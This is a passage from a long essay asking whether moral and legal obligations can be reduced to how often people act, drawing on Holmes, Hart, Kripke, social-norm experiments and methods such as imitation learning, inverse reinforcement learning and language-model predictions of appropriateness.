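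Conditional obligation has a similar limit. What a man ought to do if he kills is whatever he does in the best worlds where he kills, and he kills in all of those, so "if he kills, he ought to kill" is true. A logician can still state the unconditional duty not to kill alongside the fact that he broke it, because that duty is a standard for his conduct, like Anscombe's shopping list, whereas the old probability was an estimate that we have since replaced.

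### Law as prophecy

These predictions have all been about whether people will do their duty. We can also predict what will happen to them if they don't. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes took this approach to the law in *The Path of the Law*, a lecture published in 1897. He wrote that a legal duty is "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make a man suffer in some way if he does or fails to do certain things. People pay lawyers to find out when they are in danger of this. A lawyer doesn't mention that his client wore a white hat when he made a contract, because he foresees that the court will do the same whatever the client wore. Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know only the law to look at it as a bad man would, because a bad man may not care about right and wrong but wants to stay out of jail as much as a good man does.

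A court will fine a speeding driver whether 8 or 80 in every 100 drivers speed. The duty to obey the limit doesn't weaken as more people neglect it, which counts against the claim that an obligation is a frequency.

If a legal duty is a prediction, as Holmes held, it is hard to say which one. When a camera catches 60 of 80 speeders, the probability of a fine, given speeding, is 0.75. If the camera breaks, that probability may fall almost to 0, but the limit is still 30. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that we can say without contradiction that a man had a legal obligation but had no chance of being punished because he had bribed the police. Holmes could reply that the prediction is about what a court would do if it heard the case. The probability of a fine, given speeding *and* a trial, stays high when the camera breaks.

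The theory also makes it hard to tell a rule from a price. Holmes asked how a bad man would distinguish a fine from a tax of the same amount on the same act, and could think of only two minor differences. A contract to do a prohibited act is unlawful, and a wrongdoer who pays all the damages for a shared liability can't recover a share from the others. Holmes accepted this result and applied it to contracts, where he thought the duty to keep a promise meant only that a person who broke it would have to pay. He thought it made more sense to speak of a duty when a court will imprison someone unless he obeys its order, but he didn't want to build a theory on such cases.

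### What the judge can't predict

Hart replied to this view in *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), by comparing rules with habits. Everyone in a group may drink tea at breakfast or go to the cinema every week without any rule that they must. But in England at the time, a rule required men to bare their heads in church, and people would probably criticise a man who didn't. Hart agreed that the predictability of punishment is an important aspect of legal rules, but denied that it is the only one. A judge who punishes an offender treats the rule as her guide and the breach as her reason. A spectator might treat the rule as a prediction that judges are likely to punish people, but she doesn't. Finnis quotes a related remark by Hart, that a judge's statement that a rule is valid is "not a prophecy of but part of the reason for his decision".

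Consider a judge on a country's highest court who has to decide whether an electric scooter is a vehicle, in a case about a park that bans vehicles. If the law is only what the courts will do, she has to find it by predicting her own ruling. A statistician who has studied her record might tell her that she is 80% likely to rule against the rider. This gives her no reason to do so. Whichever way she rules, the prophecy of that ruling will have been the correct one, so she can't get the law wrong. But she is trying not to get it wrong, which is why she reads the statute and listens to the arguments. (A judge in a lower court could at least try to predict what would happen on appeal.)

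Another difficulty Hart mentions is that it takes a law to make someone a judge. A bad man who wants to predict what the courts will do has to know which people are a court, and that depends on rules about who may try cases. He could look instead for the people whose orders the bailiffs obey, but then he has to say who counts as a bailiff.

Holmes has a good reply to at least part of this. He was writing for lawyers and their clients, and said he was separating law from morals only for the purpose of learning and understanding the law. He called the law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life". A client who asks whether she can safely break a lease wants to know what a court would do, and a lawyer who offered her a theory of obligation would be wasting her money. Even Hart thought statements like Holmes's helped people understand law, though he called them "great exaggerations".

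Alf Ross, the Danish philosopher who devised the puzzle about the letter, later developed what seems to be the best version of the predictive view. In *On Law and Justice* (1958), he distinguished a legal norm from the statement that the norm is in force. The norm is a directive to judges and predicts nothing, but the statement is a prediction that judges will apply the norm because they feel bound by it. A scholar who describes Danish law can therefore make predictions, while a Danish judge follows the norms without predicting her own behaviour. The view also explains why we might hesitate to count a statute as law if no court has been willing to apply it for 200 years.

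This is a plausible account of what scholars do, but it no longer reduces the norm to a prediction. Ross's scholar predicts that judges will feel bound, and they must feel bound by something other than the scholar's forecast. The prediction therefore includes the norm, much as the ideal condition *d* did.

### Fifteen boundaries in the sea

If any obligation is a frequency, it is most likely one that comes from custom. A customary rule of international law can bind a state that never agreed to it in a treaty, so international courts sometimes have to decide when a common practice has become law.

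In *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases (Germany / Denmark; Germany / Netherlands)* (1969), the International Court of Justice considered how West Germany and its neighbours should divide the seabed between them. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to use equidistance, which assigns each part of the seabed to the nearest coast. Because the German coast curves inwards, this would have cut Germany off from much of the seabed in front of it. A 1958 convention provided for equidistance in some circumstances, but it didn't bind Germany. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the method had since become customary law, and the court considered some fifteen boundaries where states had used it or planned to.

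A statistician might have made some of the court's objections. Fifteen boundaries were a very small share of those that states might need to draw. More than half the states concerned had joined the convention or soon would, so they were presumably just applying it. Almost all the boundaries ran between coasts that faced each other, while the German dispute was about coasts side by side.

The court added that many more examples would not have been enough either, writing that "the frequency, or even habitual character of the acts is not in itself enough." States must also believe that the law requires them to act this way, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. The judges noted that states perform many ceremonial acts almost without fail, but out of courtesy, convenience or tradition. They also cited the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which an earlier international court held that states' frequent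 failure to prosecute would not show that they felt obliged to refrain.

If states would use equidistance equally often whether they felt bound to or merely found it convenient, then by Bayes' theorem each new boundary leaves the odds between these two explanations unchanged. To tell them apart, we need another kind of evidence, such as whether other states protest when one uses a different method, and whether that state makes excuses.

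Frequency still matters for custom. The court required a practice to be "extensive and virtually uniform" for a treaty rule to become customary law within a few years, but a speed limit is valid from the day it comes into force, before anybody has obeyed it. Even for custom, the frequency claim leaves out the belief in a duty, which raises a well-known puzzle. If a custom becomes law only when states believe that it already is law, the first states to believe this are mistaken. Some lawyers reply that those states need only think the practice *ought* to be law, in which case the explanation of the new norm starts from a normative belief.

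Hart's own theory has a similar weakness. He thought a social rule exists when people follow a practice and treat it as a standard for criticising each other. *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law* raises two objections. People may have obligations to future generations that go well beyond what they actually do. People also generally stand back from the kerb before crossing a busy road, and have good reason to, but no rule requires it. If these examples are right, the frequency of a behaviour and people's reasons for it are not enough to establish a duty.

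### 68 plus 57

The trouble also arises for rules simpler than those of courts and governments, such as addition. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke supposes that he has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, he answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he may always have meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All his past answers fit both rules, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 correct and 5 a mistake.

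Kripke has three objections to the obvious reply that she is disposed to answer 125, with a probability we could estimate. First, her dispositions are finite, because she would die before she finished reading some numbers, whereas addition covers all numbers. Second, she is disposed to make mistakes. If she forgets to carry the 1 six times in ten, her most probable answer is 115, and a theory that identified the rule with her dispositions would imply that 115 was correct for her. Third, even a perfect forecast of her answer would leave out what she *should* answer, given what she means by "plus". Like the judge, she isn't trying to predict herself when she works out the sum.

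A statistician might say that we should prefer addition to quus because it is the simpler hypothesis. This is a sensible way to choose between hypotheses, but Kripke replies that it leaves open what fact the hypotheses are about. It also doesn't deal with mistakes, because the best model for predicting the answers of a woman who often forgets to carry would include her forgetting.

Some philosophers think that Kripke's last objection claims too much. She might have a good reason to lie, so the fact that 125 is correct doesn't by itself mean that she ought to say it. This seems right, but the dispositional theory still has to explain why 125 is correct.

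Robert Brandom, another American philosopher, makes a more general point in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Any finite run of past behaviour fits many regularities, and whatever a person does next, it will continue some of them and break others. A driver who has never gone above 28 on a certain road may be following the rule "stay below 30", or "stay below 35", or "stay below 30 until April". If she drives at 33 in May, she has broken only the first of these. The record of her speeds can't determine whether she has made a mistake. (People who try to infer a person's goals from her behaviour have a similar problem.)

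We can't identify the right rule just by looking at what other people punish, because their past punishments also fit many rules, and people sometimes punish the wrong person. If the rule forbade whatever they were disposed to punish, a wrongful conviction would be impossible. Brandom concludes that we can't explain norms entirely in terms of regularities. He bases them instead on the way people treat each other as committed and entitled to things, which he describes in normative terms from the start.

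### Ideal conditions and biological functions

One reply to Kripke is that a person means the rule she would follow under ideal conditions, with unlimited memory and time and no distractions. This condition plays the same role as *d* in the probability of A given *d*. She answers 115 on most days, but the probability that she answers 125 given ideal conditions is 1.

Kripke answered that we can't describe these conditions without circularity or guesswork. If we define them as the conditions in which she gives the answer that fits what she means, we have assumed what we wanted to explain. If we instead suppose that she has a brain large enough for numbers of any length, nobody knows what she would say, and she might go mad. The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1990) replied that scientists use idealisations all the time. They accept the ideal gas laws, although nobody knows everything that would happen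 if molecules met the conditions those laws describe.

Fodor's reply is fairly convincing about very long numbers, where we can naturally say that she runs out of time. It works less well for mistakes. We can specify without circularity that she has slept well and checks her work twice, and she will then make fewer slips. But if she never understood carrying, she will still answer 115 under those conditions. We can count her misunderstanding as a departure from ideal conditions only if we already know that 115 is wrong.

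Ruth Millikan, in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), bases the standard on evolution instead. The function of a heart is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, which is why hearts exist now. A heart that stops has malfunctioned, whatever other hearts are doing. Hardly any sperm fertilise an egg, but that is still their function. Millikan can therefore explain in descriptive terms, without relying on what usually happens, how something can fail to do what it is supposed to do. She can also exclude some of the strange rules that fit past behaviour equally well, because they don't explain why the behaviour was useful.

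Evolution may not always select a single rule. A frog snaps at flies, but also at small dark pellets if someone throws them. Nearly every small dark moving thing in the ponds where frogs evolved was a fly, so evolution could be described as selecting frogs for catching flies or for snapping at small dark moving things. A frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake under the first description but acted correctly under the second. Millikan chooses the first because flies, not dark things as such, fed the frog's ancestors. Her critics think that natural selection doesn't settle which description is right.

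Even if she is right about frogs, a biological function doesn't by itself create an obligation. Jealousy or violence may have helped some people's ancestors have more children, and so might have a function in her sense. A man who feels no jealousy would then be failing to do something natural selection shaped his ancestors to do, but he wouldn't have neglected any duty.

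## Do people take what is common to be what is right?

Hart used an example about tea at breakfast to separate a habit from a rule, but people rarely stop to make that distinction when they decide whether something is acceptable. If they tend to treat common acts as right, any record of their moral opinions will partly reflect what they think other people do.

Psychologists call what people in a group usually do a descriptive norm, and what they approve or disapprove of an injunctive norm. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a library, where most people speak quietly and most approve of doing so. The two norms can differ. For instance, people may approve of sustainable shopping but think hardly anyone does it.

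An injunctive norm is still a fact about attitudes, which a pollster could measure, and a whole town might approve of something cruel. So inferring that others approve of a common act is different from inferring that the act is right. The experiments suggest that people readily infer approval from how common an act is, but are much slower to infer that it is right.

### Four hours of television

Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked 92 people online about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. About a third guessed the average amount, another third gave the ideal amount, and the rest gave the normal amount. For television, the mean answers were 4.00 hours for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal amount. For lies told in a week, the means were about 24, 3 and 8, in the same order.

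The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 items (70%), compared with about a third expected by chance. In one of the six exceptions, people thought it normal for a doctor to run about 18 minutes late, slightly more than their estimate of the average and far more than the ideal of four. When Bear and Knobe repeated the study with a larger sample, three of the six were exceptions again, so they doubt that "normal" is simply a weighted mixture of the average and the ideal. They had chosen items for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ.

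A further experiment tested whether learning what is good changes what people call normal. Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar", and showed 302 people 100 stagnars of different lengths for a second each. Every stagnar had a grade from A to F for how well it worked, and the best length varied between participants. Some participants then adjusted a picture until it looked like a normal stagnar, and they set it closer to the best length than the average alone would explain. Others had to produce an *average* stagnar, and their answers shifted slightly away from the best length. So people can separate the average from the ideal when asked for the average.

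Judgments of normality are poor data for separating what people think is common from what they think is right, whether the aim is to describe a culture or to train a language model. Someone who says that three hours of television is normal might think that people watch four and should watch two, or might think that people watch three and see nothing wrong with it.

These results show that people's values affect what they call normal. Bear and Knobe suspect that what people call normal also affects their values, though they admit the evidence is limited. They cite an experiment in which children who heard that members of a group always eat orange berries concluded that it would be wrong for a member to eat another kind. Perhaps the children first decided that eating orange berries was normal, and "normal" already meant something partly good.

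### Telling people that most others do it

Several studies have looked for the same inference in adults. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) used the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories, and found that participants strongly associated "common" with "moral". In later experiments, participants inferred approval from frequency and frequency from approval, and confused the two when recalling what they had read. Information about frequency also influenced their own moral judgments.

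*The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) confirmed the effect on moral judgment in nine experiments. Participants judged both selfish and generous acts to be more moral when common than when rare. In a press release from Karolinska Institutet (2017), Lindström suggested that this could explain why moral attitudes change over time.

The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* draws on a survey of more than 35,000 people in 31 countries, who rated how common and how justified eight questionable acts were, such as cheating on taxes. People who thought an act was common tended to find it more justified than others did. Each person also tended to be more lenient about the acts they thought common than about the ones they thought rare. But a survey can't show which opinion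 came first. Someone who cheats on their taxes and sees no harm in it may assume that everybody else cheats too.

Deutchman and colleagues studied how much learning how common an act is changes people's minds about it. They ran a pilot and five main studies online, with 2,671 people in total. In the main studies, participants read short stories about acts such as talking in a library, cheating on a test, stealing a colleague's lunch or wearing socks with sandals, and rated each act on scales from 0 to 100. After trivia questions meant to disguise the purpose, they read the stories again. This time, half of them were told that 80% of the people in the story were doing the act, and the other half that 20% were. Then they rated everything again.

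The changes below are in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Rating | After hearing that 80% do it | After hearing that 20% do it |
|---|---|---|
| Other people approve of it | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| Other people think it is moral | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| I think it is moral | +0.007 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| I would do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

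Hearing that an act was common greatly changed people's beliefs about what others approve of, but hardly changed what they themselves thought was moral. These results cover only acts that people tend to regard as bad, because the ratings of good acts were already near the top of the scale.

Similarly, participants who heard 80% and those who heard 20% differed by 24 to 30 points in their ratings of other people's approval, but by only one to six points in their own moral judgments. This small effect on moral judgment was in the direction that Lindström and colleagues reported, and it was largest for conventions, such as keeping quiet in a library. For harmful acts, such as stealing from colleagues, people's own judgments became slightly harsher whichever figure they heard.

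The effect may have been smaller because these acts were familiar. Nearly everyone already has a view about stealing lunches, so how common it is has little influence on their judgment. Participants may also have been reluctant to admit that they follow the crowd, since it is more flattering to think that other people do. Deutchman and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to people outside rich Western countries.

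### Wood from the Petrified Forest

How common people think a behaviour is can also change what they do. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, tested this in Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors were stealing more than a ton of fossilised wood a month. The park's signs carried complaints about the scale of the theft. The researchers suspected that such signs increased theft by advertising how many people stole.

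Researchers put one of four signs at the start of each of three paths, laid 20 marked pieces of wood along each path, and counted how many were missing after two hours. They then replaced the missing pieces and changed the sign. Over five weekends, 2,655 visitors passed through.

| Message on the sign | Pieces taken | Share taken |
|---|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | 5 of 300 | 1.67% |
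| Please leave the wood in the park | 16 of 300 | 5.33% |
| The vast majority of visitors have left the wood | 15 of 300 | 5.00% |
| Many visitors have removed the wood | 19 of 240 | 7.92% |

Visitors took the most wood after reading a sign that said many others had taken it, and the least after reading a sign that asked them not to. The amount taken with each of these signs differed significantly from the amount taken with the other three combined.

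The result is weaker than its fame suggests. Every path had a sign, so the experiment can't show that signs describing theft as common led to more theft than having no sign. The difference between the "many have removed" and "the vast majority have left" signs was not significant by itself. The statistical tests also treated each piece of wood as a separate case, although one visitor could have taken several.

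Both messages can be true of the same park. If 500,000 people visit and 3% take a piece of wood, then 15,000 have taken wood and 485,000 have left it. So a difference in theft between the two signs need not come from different beliefs about the probability of stealing. Cialdini and colleagues think that a norm guides behaviour only when people pay attention to it, and "many have removed" draws attention to the thieves.

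Nobody asked the visitors whether they thought stealing was right, but the marked pieces came from the park's "conscience pile" of wood that thieves had later posted back, often with long apologies. This suggests that those thieves had come to think stealing was wrong, even though many others did it too.

### When practice and approval conflict

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, put the two kinds of norm in conflict in the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. The experimenters led dictators to believe that other dictators had been selfish or fair, and that other dictators thought they ought to be selfish or fair.

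Dictators' choices followed what they expected others to do when this conflicted with what they believed others thought right. Once Bicchieri and Xiao controlled for what dictators expected others to do, beliefs about what others thought right had no significant effect. From the choices alone, one could learn what these dictators believed was common, but almost nothing about what they believed people approved of.

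It doesn't follow that the dictators thought selfishness was right. In a related game, the public goods game, people distinguished what others would do from what was right. Each player can keep her money or pay it into a common pot that benefits everyone. Kölle and Quercia report in *The influence of empirical and normative expectations on cooperation* (2021) that players thought paying in everything was most appropriate, but expected others to pay in only half.

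However, when players knew what the others had paid in, they thought it appropriate to match that amount. The norm here is to do one's share if others do theirs, so frequency is part of the norm. Like the driver's duty to slow down near a child, this obligation depends on a probability but is not itself a probability.

Conditional cooperation can also make frequency an unreliable guide to what people think is right. In *Norms and norm change*, Alger (2025) models people who have a personal moral norm but cooperate only if enough others do. Suppose that ten neighbours all believe that everybody ought to help clear snow from their street. One goes out regardless, another goes once one person is out, a third once two are out, and so on, so all ten end up shovelling. Then the one who always starts moves away, and the new neighbour, who shares the belief, waits for somebody else to begin, so nobody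 goes out. The frequency of shovelling has fallen from 100% to 0%, although all ten neighbours believe that everybody ought to help.

### When frequency is good evidence

It can be reasonable to infer a norm from how common an act is. Cialdini and colleagues point out that common acts are often effective, so a person who copies the majority usually chooses well and saves effort. Frequency can also be evidence of a rule.

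Suppose a visitor to a library thinks it equally likely that there is a rule of silence and that there isn't. If there is a rule, each reader will be quiet with probability 0.95. If there isn't, each will be quiet with probability 0.6, because many people are quiet when they read anyway. She sees ten readers, all quiet. If they behave independently, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds in favour of a rule by

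(0.95 / 0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 99,

so she should now be 99% sure that there is one.

The participants in Deutchman and colleagues' studies behaved somewhat like this visitor. The more common they already thought an act was, the less their beliefs about approval rose when they heard that most people did it. We would expect this if they treated the figure as evidence, since those who already thought the act was common had less to learn from it.

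The evidence is much weaker if people copy each other. If nine of the ten readers are quiet only because the first one is, the visitor has in effect made a single observation. The odds rise to about 1.6 to 1, so she should be only 61% sure. The same applies to a custom that each generation follows because the last one did.

How common a practice is is also weak evidence of whether it is right if people would follow it whether or not it was right, which was the trouble with the fifteen boundaries at sea. Slavery was legal and ordinary in many societies for centuries, but it would have been just as profitable for slaveholders whether it was wrong or not. An observer who inferred that most free people accepted it would often have been correct. Enslaved people had the best reason to object, but they had no say in whether slavery continued, and a count of what slaveholders did would have left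 out their opinion.

Other practices last because their harm is rare or slow to appear. A driver who has drunk too much usually gets home safely, and every safe journey makes drink-driving seem a little more reasonable to him and his friends.

People sometimes begin to object to a common practice, which would be hard to explain if they judged acts only by how common they were. *Global directions of change in moral norms* tests an explanation based on moral arguments, using 33 moral issues and survey data from 94 societies. Opinion tended to move towards the side better supported by what the paper calls individualizing arguments (roughly, arguments about harm and fairness). The effect was stronger in societies that relied more on such arguments. Frequency may still help a new view spread once enough people hold it, but the first people to condemn a common practice must have had some other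 reason.

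## Can a machine learn norms by imitating people?

A machine that watches people or reads what they write might learn what they do, what they judge appropriate, or which rules best explain both. In a library, it might learn how often readers talk, how many people disapprove of talking, or whether there is a rule of silence.

### Copying what people do

In imitation learning, developers train a system to reproduce people's actions, using records of what people did in different situations. The system learns how probable each action is in each situation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this does not require assuming that people chose the best available actions.

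Suppose developers train a driving system on the hundred drivers from the road with the 30 limit, 80 of whom speed. A common way to train it is to impose a penalty of −ln q for each driver, where q is the probability the system gave to what that driver did. If the system gives speeding a probability of s, its average penalty is

−0.8 ln s − 0.2 ln(1 − s).

The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.50, when s, the probability the system gives to speeding, is 0.8. If s were only 0.01, the average penalty would be about 3.69. So a perfect imitator of these drivers speeds 80% of the time, and the training penalizes a law-abiding system more heavily. If the developers make the system always take the most likely action, it speeds every time.

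More detailed data would make the copy more accurate but not more lawful. If drivers slow down only for cameras, the system will do the same. If the developers trained it only on the 20 drivers who kept to the limit, it would keep to the limit too. But they would have to know the limit to pick out those drivers, just as somebody had to know the law to work out who satisfies the ideal condition *d*.

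### Working out what people want

An imitator has little guidance in situations that the data don't cover. It might do better if it knew what people were trying to achieve.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Developers define the reward as a number, which in chess can be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A reward for cleaning a table or driving well is much harder to write down. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, tries to infer the reward from people's behaviour. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published use of the method, researchers at Google inferred from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Google Maps could then use these preferences to recommend routes, and route quality improved by 16–24%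 by the researchers' measure.

To infer a reward, one has to assume something about how people pursue it. A common assumption is that they are noisily rational, so they choose better actions more often, but not always. Formally, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably people pick the better option. The odds of speeding on our road are 4 to 1, so

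β × (reward for speeding − reward for keeping to the limit) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

If β is 1, the drivers prefer speeding by 1.39 points. If β is 10, they prefer it by only 0.139 points and are very consistent. If β is −1, they prefer keeping to the limit by 1.39 points and usually do the opposite of what they want. The record of their speeds fits all three equally well. (Developers use nearly the same formula to learn from people's choices between two answers.)

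Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's goals into actions, including her reasoning, biases and mistakes. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because one can always define a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

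Consider a woman who drives at 36 on this road every morning. Here are four explanations.

- She wants to do exactly what she does, and she succeeds.
- She wants nothing, and drives at 36 out of habit.
- She wants to do anything except what she does, and always fails.
- She wants to arrive quickly and safely, but underestimates the risk of an accident.

Most people would find the last explanation the most sensible. But watching her for longer wouldn't help us choose. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and all four explanations can still fit perfectly.

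Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the woman's behaviour, and the first three contain hardly anything else, so they are among the simplest. The last also has to specify which risks she misjudges and by how much. Reversing both her goals and her planner in that explanation produces the same behaviour and adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether she wants to be safe or wants to crash.

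The argument about mirror images seems convincing, provided that nobody designs the programming language to get a particular result. Armstrong and Mindermann are less sure that sensible explanations are always more complex than silly ones, and present this as a conjecture. They support it by pointing out that human biases are intricate and that people disagree a lot about what is rational.

They describe their result as an instance of Hume's problem. An observer needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and can't get these from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions. People can read each other's goals and often agree about them, so they must share some of these assumptions. Few people would object to assuming that travellers who use Google Maps want to get somewhere without wasting time. It is riskier to assume that people who smoke, or who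 put off seeing a doctor, are doing what they really want.

Later researchers have mostly studied how much a wrong assumption matters. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) determined exactly which rewards remain possible under each of the most common assumptions about human behaviour, and how far people can depart from an assumption before it leads to faulty conclusions. They note that most methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, although psychologists have found that people often do neither. They also report that other researchers tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step and had serious practical difficulties. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) repeats that behaviour does not determine the reward unless one assumes the correct link between them. *The Limits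 of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem from an agent's goals to its beliefs about how the world works.

People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of somebody who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that her choices eventually get close to the best ones, we can learn which option is best for her, but no method is guaranteed to learn how much better it is than the others. If we also assume that she is noisily rational and that her estimates become accurate, we can recover the sizes of the differences. These sizes matter for obligations, because two people may both prefer keeping promises to finishing crosswords but differ greatly in how much more they care about promises.

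Even with a perfect method, a machine that watched a skilled burglar would infer what he wants and where he goes wrong, but not whether he ought to burgle houses. It could then help him do so more efficiently. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the reward as the "ought" in Hume's problem, which is reasonable if the aim is to serve one person's interests, but moral and legal duties often require people to do what they would rather not.

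### Predicting what people find appropriate

We can ask people what they think of an act instead of inferring their opinion from their behaviour. Language models learn from text that includes many complaints, apologies and advice, so they might learn people's judgments as well as their habits.

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested this by pairing 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 combinations, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. There were also 555 participants, all from the United States, who each rated 50 combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked language models to estimate the average rating for every combination.

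OpenAI's GPT-4.5 explained 89% of the variance in the average ratings. In a second study, GPT-5 explained 91% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 explained 82%. The researchers also compared how far each model's and each participant's ratings were from the average. Participants could give only whole numbers, so the last column shows the result when the models' estimates are rounded too.

| Model | Average error, in points | Participants it beat | Participants it beat with whole numbers |
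|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The comparison favours the models, because they were predicting the average while the participants were giving their own opinions. Suppose half the participants rate kissing in a cinema 3 and half rate it 7. A model that answers 5 has no error, while every participant is off by two points. Yet they all reported their own views correctly, and might all have guessed 5 if asked to predict the average.

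Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference and suggest giving people the same task in future. They defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is more an estimate of a shared standard than a personal preference. That is plausible for belching at a job interview, which even a participant who doesn't mind it would probably rate low, but less plausible where people disagree about what the standard should be.

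The models also made similar mistakes. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73 and two of the other three models were also too low. The participants were probably thinking of hymns and scripture, whereas the low estimates would suit reading a novel. All four models underestimated the rating for mumbling in a cinema by at least two points, perhaps because "mumble" usually sounds like a criticism, although in a cinema mumbling is better than talking aloud. Since the errors tend to be in the same direction, averaging several models' answers would remove only some of them.

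Even so, the study is good evidence that a system can learn a great deal about injunctive norms, at least American ones, from text alone. This is an advance on copying behaviour. For example, one of the combinations in the study was doing a jigsaw puzzle in a park. Hardly anyone does this, so the threshold rule would forbid it, but people can still rate it as perfectly appropriate.

However, the models predicted average attitudes. An average of 5 might mean that everyone rates an act 5, or that half the country rates it 1 and the other half 9. The average can't distinguish these cases, just as the single probability couldn't distinguish taking the stairs from eating meat on Fridays.

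### Following a norm as completing a pattern

Someone could predict very well what other people will approve of without being inclined to act on those predictions. According to the theory of appropriateness, developed mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, predicting and deciding what to do are the same process. This theory is probably the strongest case for the view that following a norm is a matter of likelihood.

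*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating people as if they had a language model in their brains. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea in more detail. On this account, a person acts by completing a pattern, as though working out what somebody like her would do in her position.

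In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that a friend asked her to save it for him, the most likely continuation is that she eats the banana instead. Remembering that eating apples is forbidden would also make her less likely to eat the apple, probably by more, and she would recall the prohibition in many more situations than her friend's request.

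The theory defines norms in terms of conventions and sanctions. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent, such as driving on the left. A sanction is anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval. An act is normative when people who are mostly strangers to each other have a convention of approving of it or of disapproving of the alternative.

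This definition avoids several faults of the frequency claim. Playing the oboe is rare, but nobody makes a practice of disapproving of it. People may criticise and fine speeders even on a road where most drivers speed. The definition also counts Hart's men who bared their heads in church as following a norm, but not his tea drinkers.

Sanctions also work differently here from rewards and punishments. If a woman tells a friend that the prime minister has behaved disgracefully, the prime minister isn't punished, because he or she will never hear of it. But the friend remembers the remark, and it changes what he expects of people in that office. Someone can therefore learn a norm without ever being punished for breaking it.

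Leibo and colleagues also argue that rationality is a norm of this kind. Economists and engineers learn to weigh the consequences of each option, and their colleagues criticise them when they neglect to do so. The Hadza people of Tanzania make excellent hunting bows, but expert bow makers didn't know about some of the trade-offs in the design, and many explained their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way. On this view, a thought or an action is rational if it is a probable completion given the standards of reasoning active in the situation.

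They claim that their theory is simpler than theories on which people maximise some reward, because those need both a drive to maximise and a list of what people value. This is doubtful, since the one mechanism in their theory is a network that has already absorbed the writings of a whole culture, and most of the complexity is in its training. They acknowledge that they start from an existing society and that the theory has less to say about where culture first came from. They have a good objection to inverse reinforcement learning. That method usually assumes that a person's goals stay fixed, but someone who moves from rock to electronic music may simply have changed her mind.

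Even in this theory, the probability of a completion measures how likely Alice is to comply with a norm, not what the norm is. Leibo and colleagues point out that if the banana were a plate, Alice would be very unlikely to eat it. Suppose that apples are forbidden and that she is just as unlikely to eat one. Eating the apple would break a rule, while eating the plate would only be bizarre. The theory can explain this difference, but only by reference to what people conventionally disapprove of, because the two acts are equally probable.

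This reply is harder to make for the account of rationality. Leibo and colleagues discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The quick answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. They explain well why the wrong answer comes to mind first and how a longer chain of reasoning leads to the right one. But if everyone in a community stopped at 10 cents and scolded anyone who went further, 5 would still be correct, which is close to Kripke's point about people who forget to carry.

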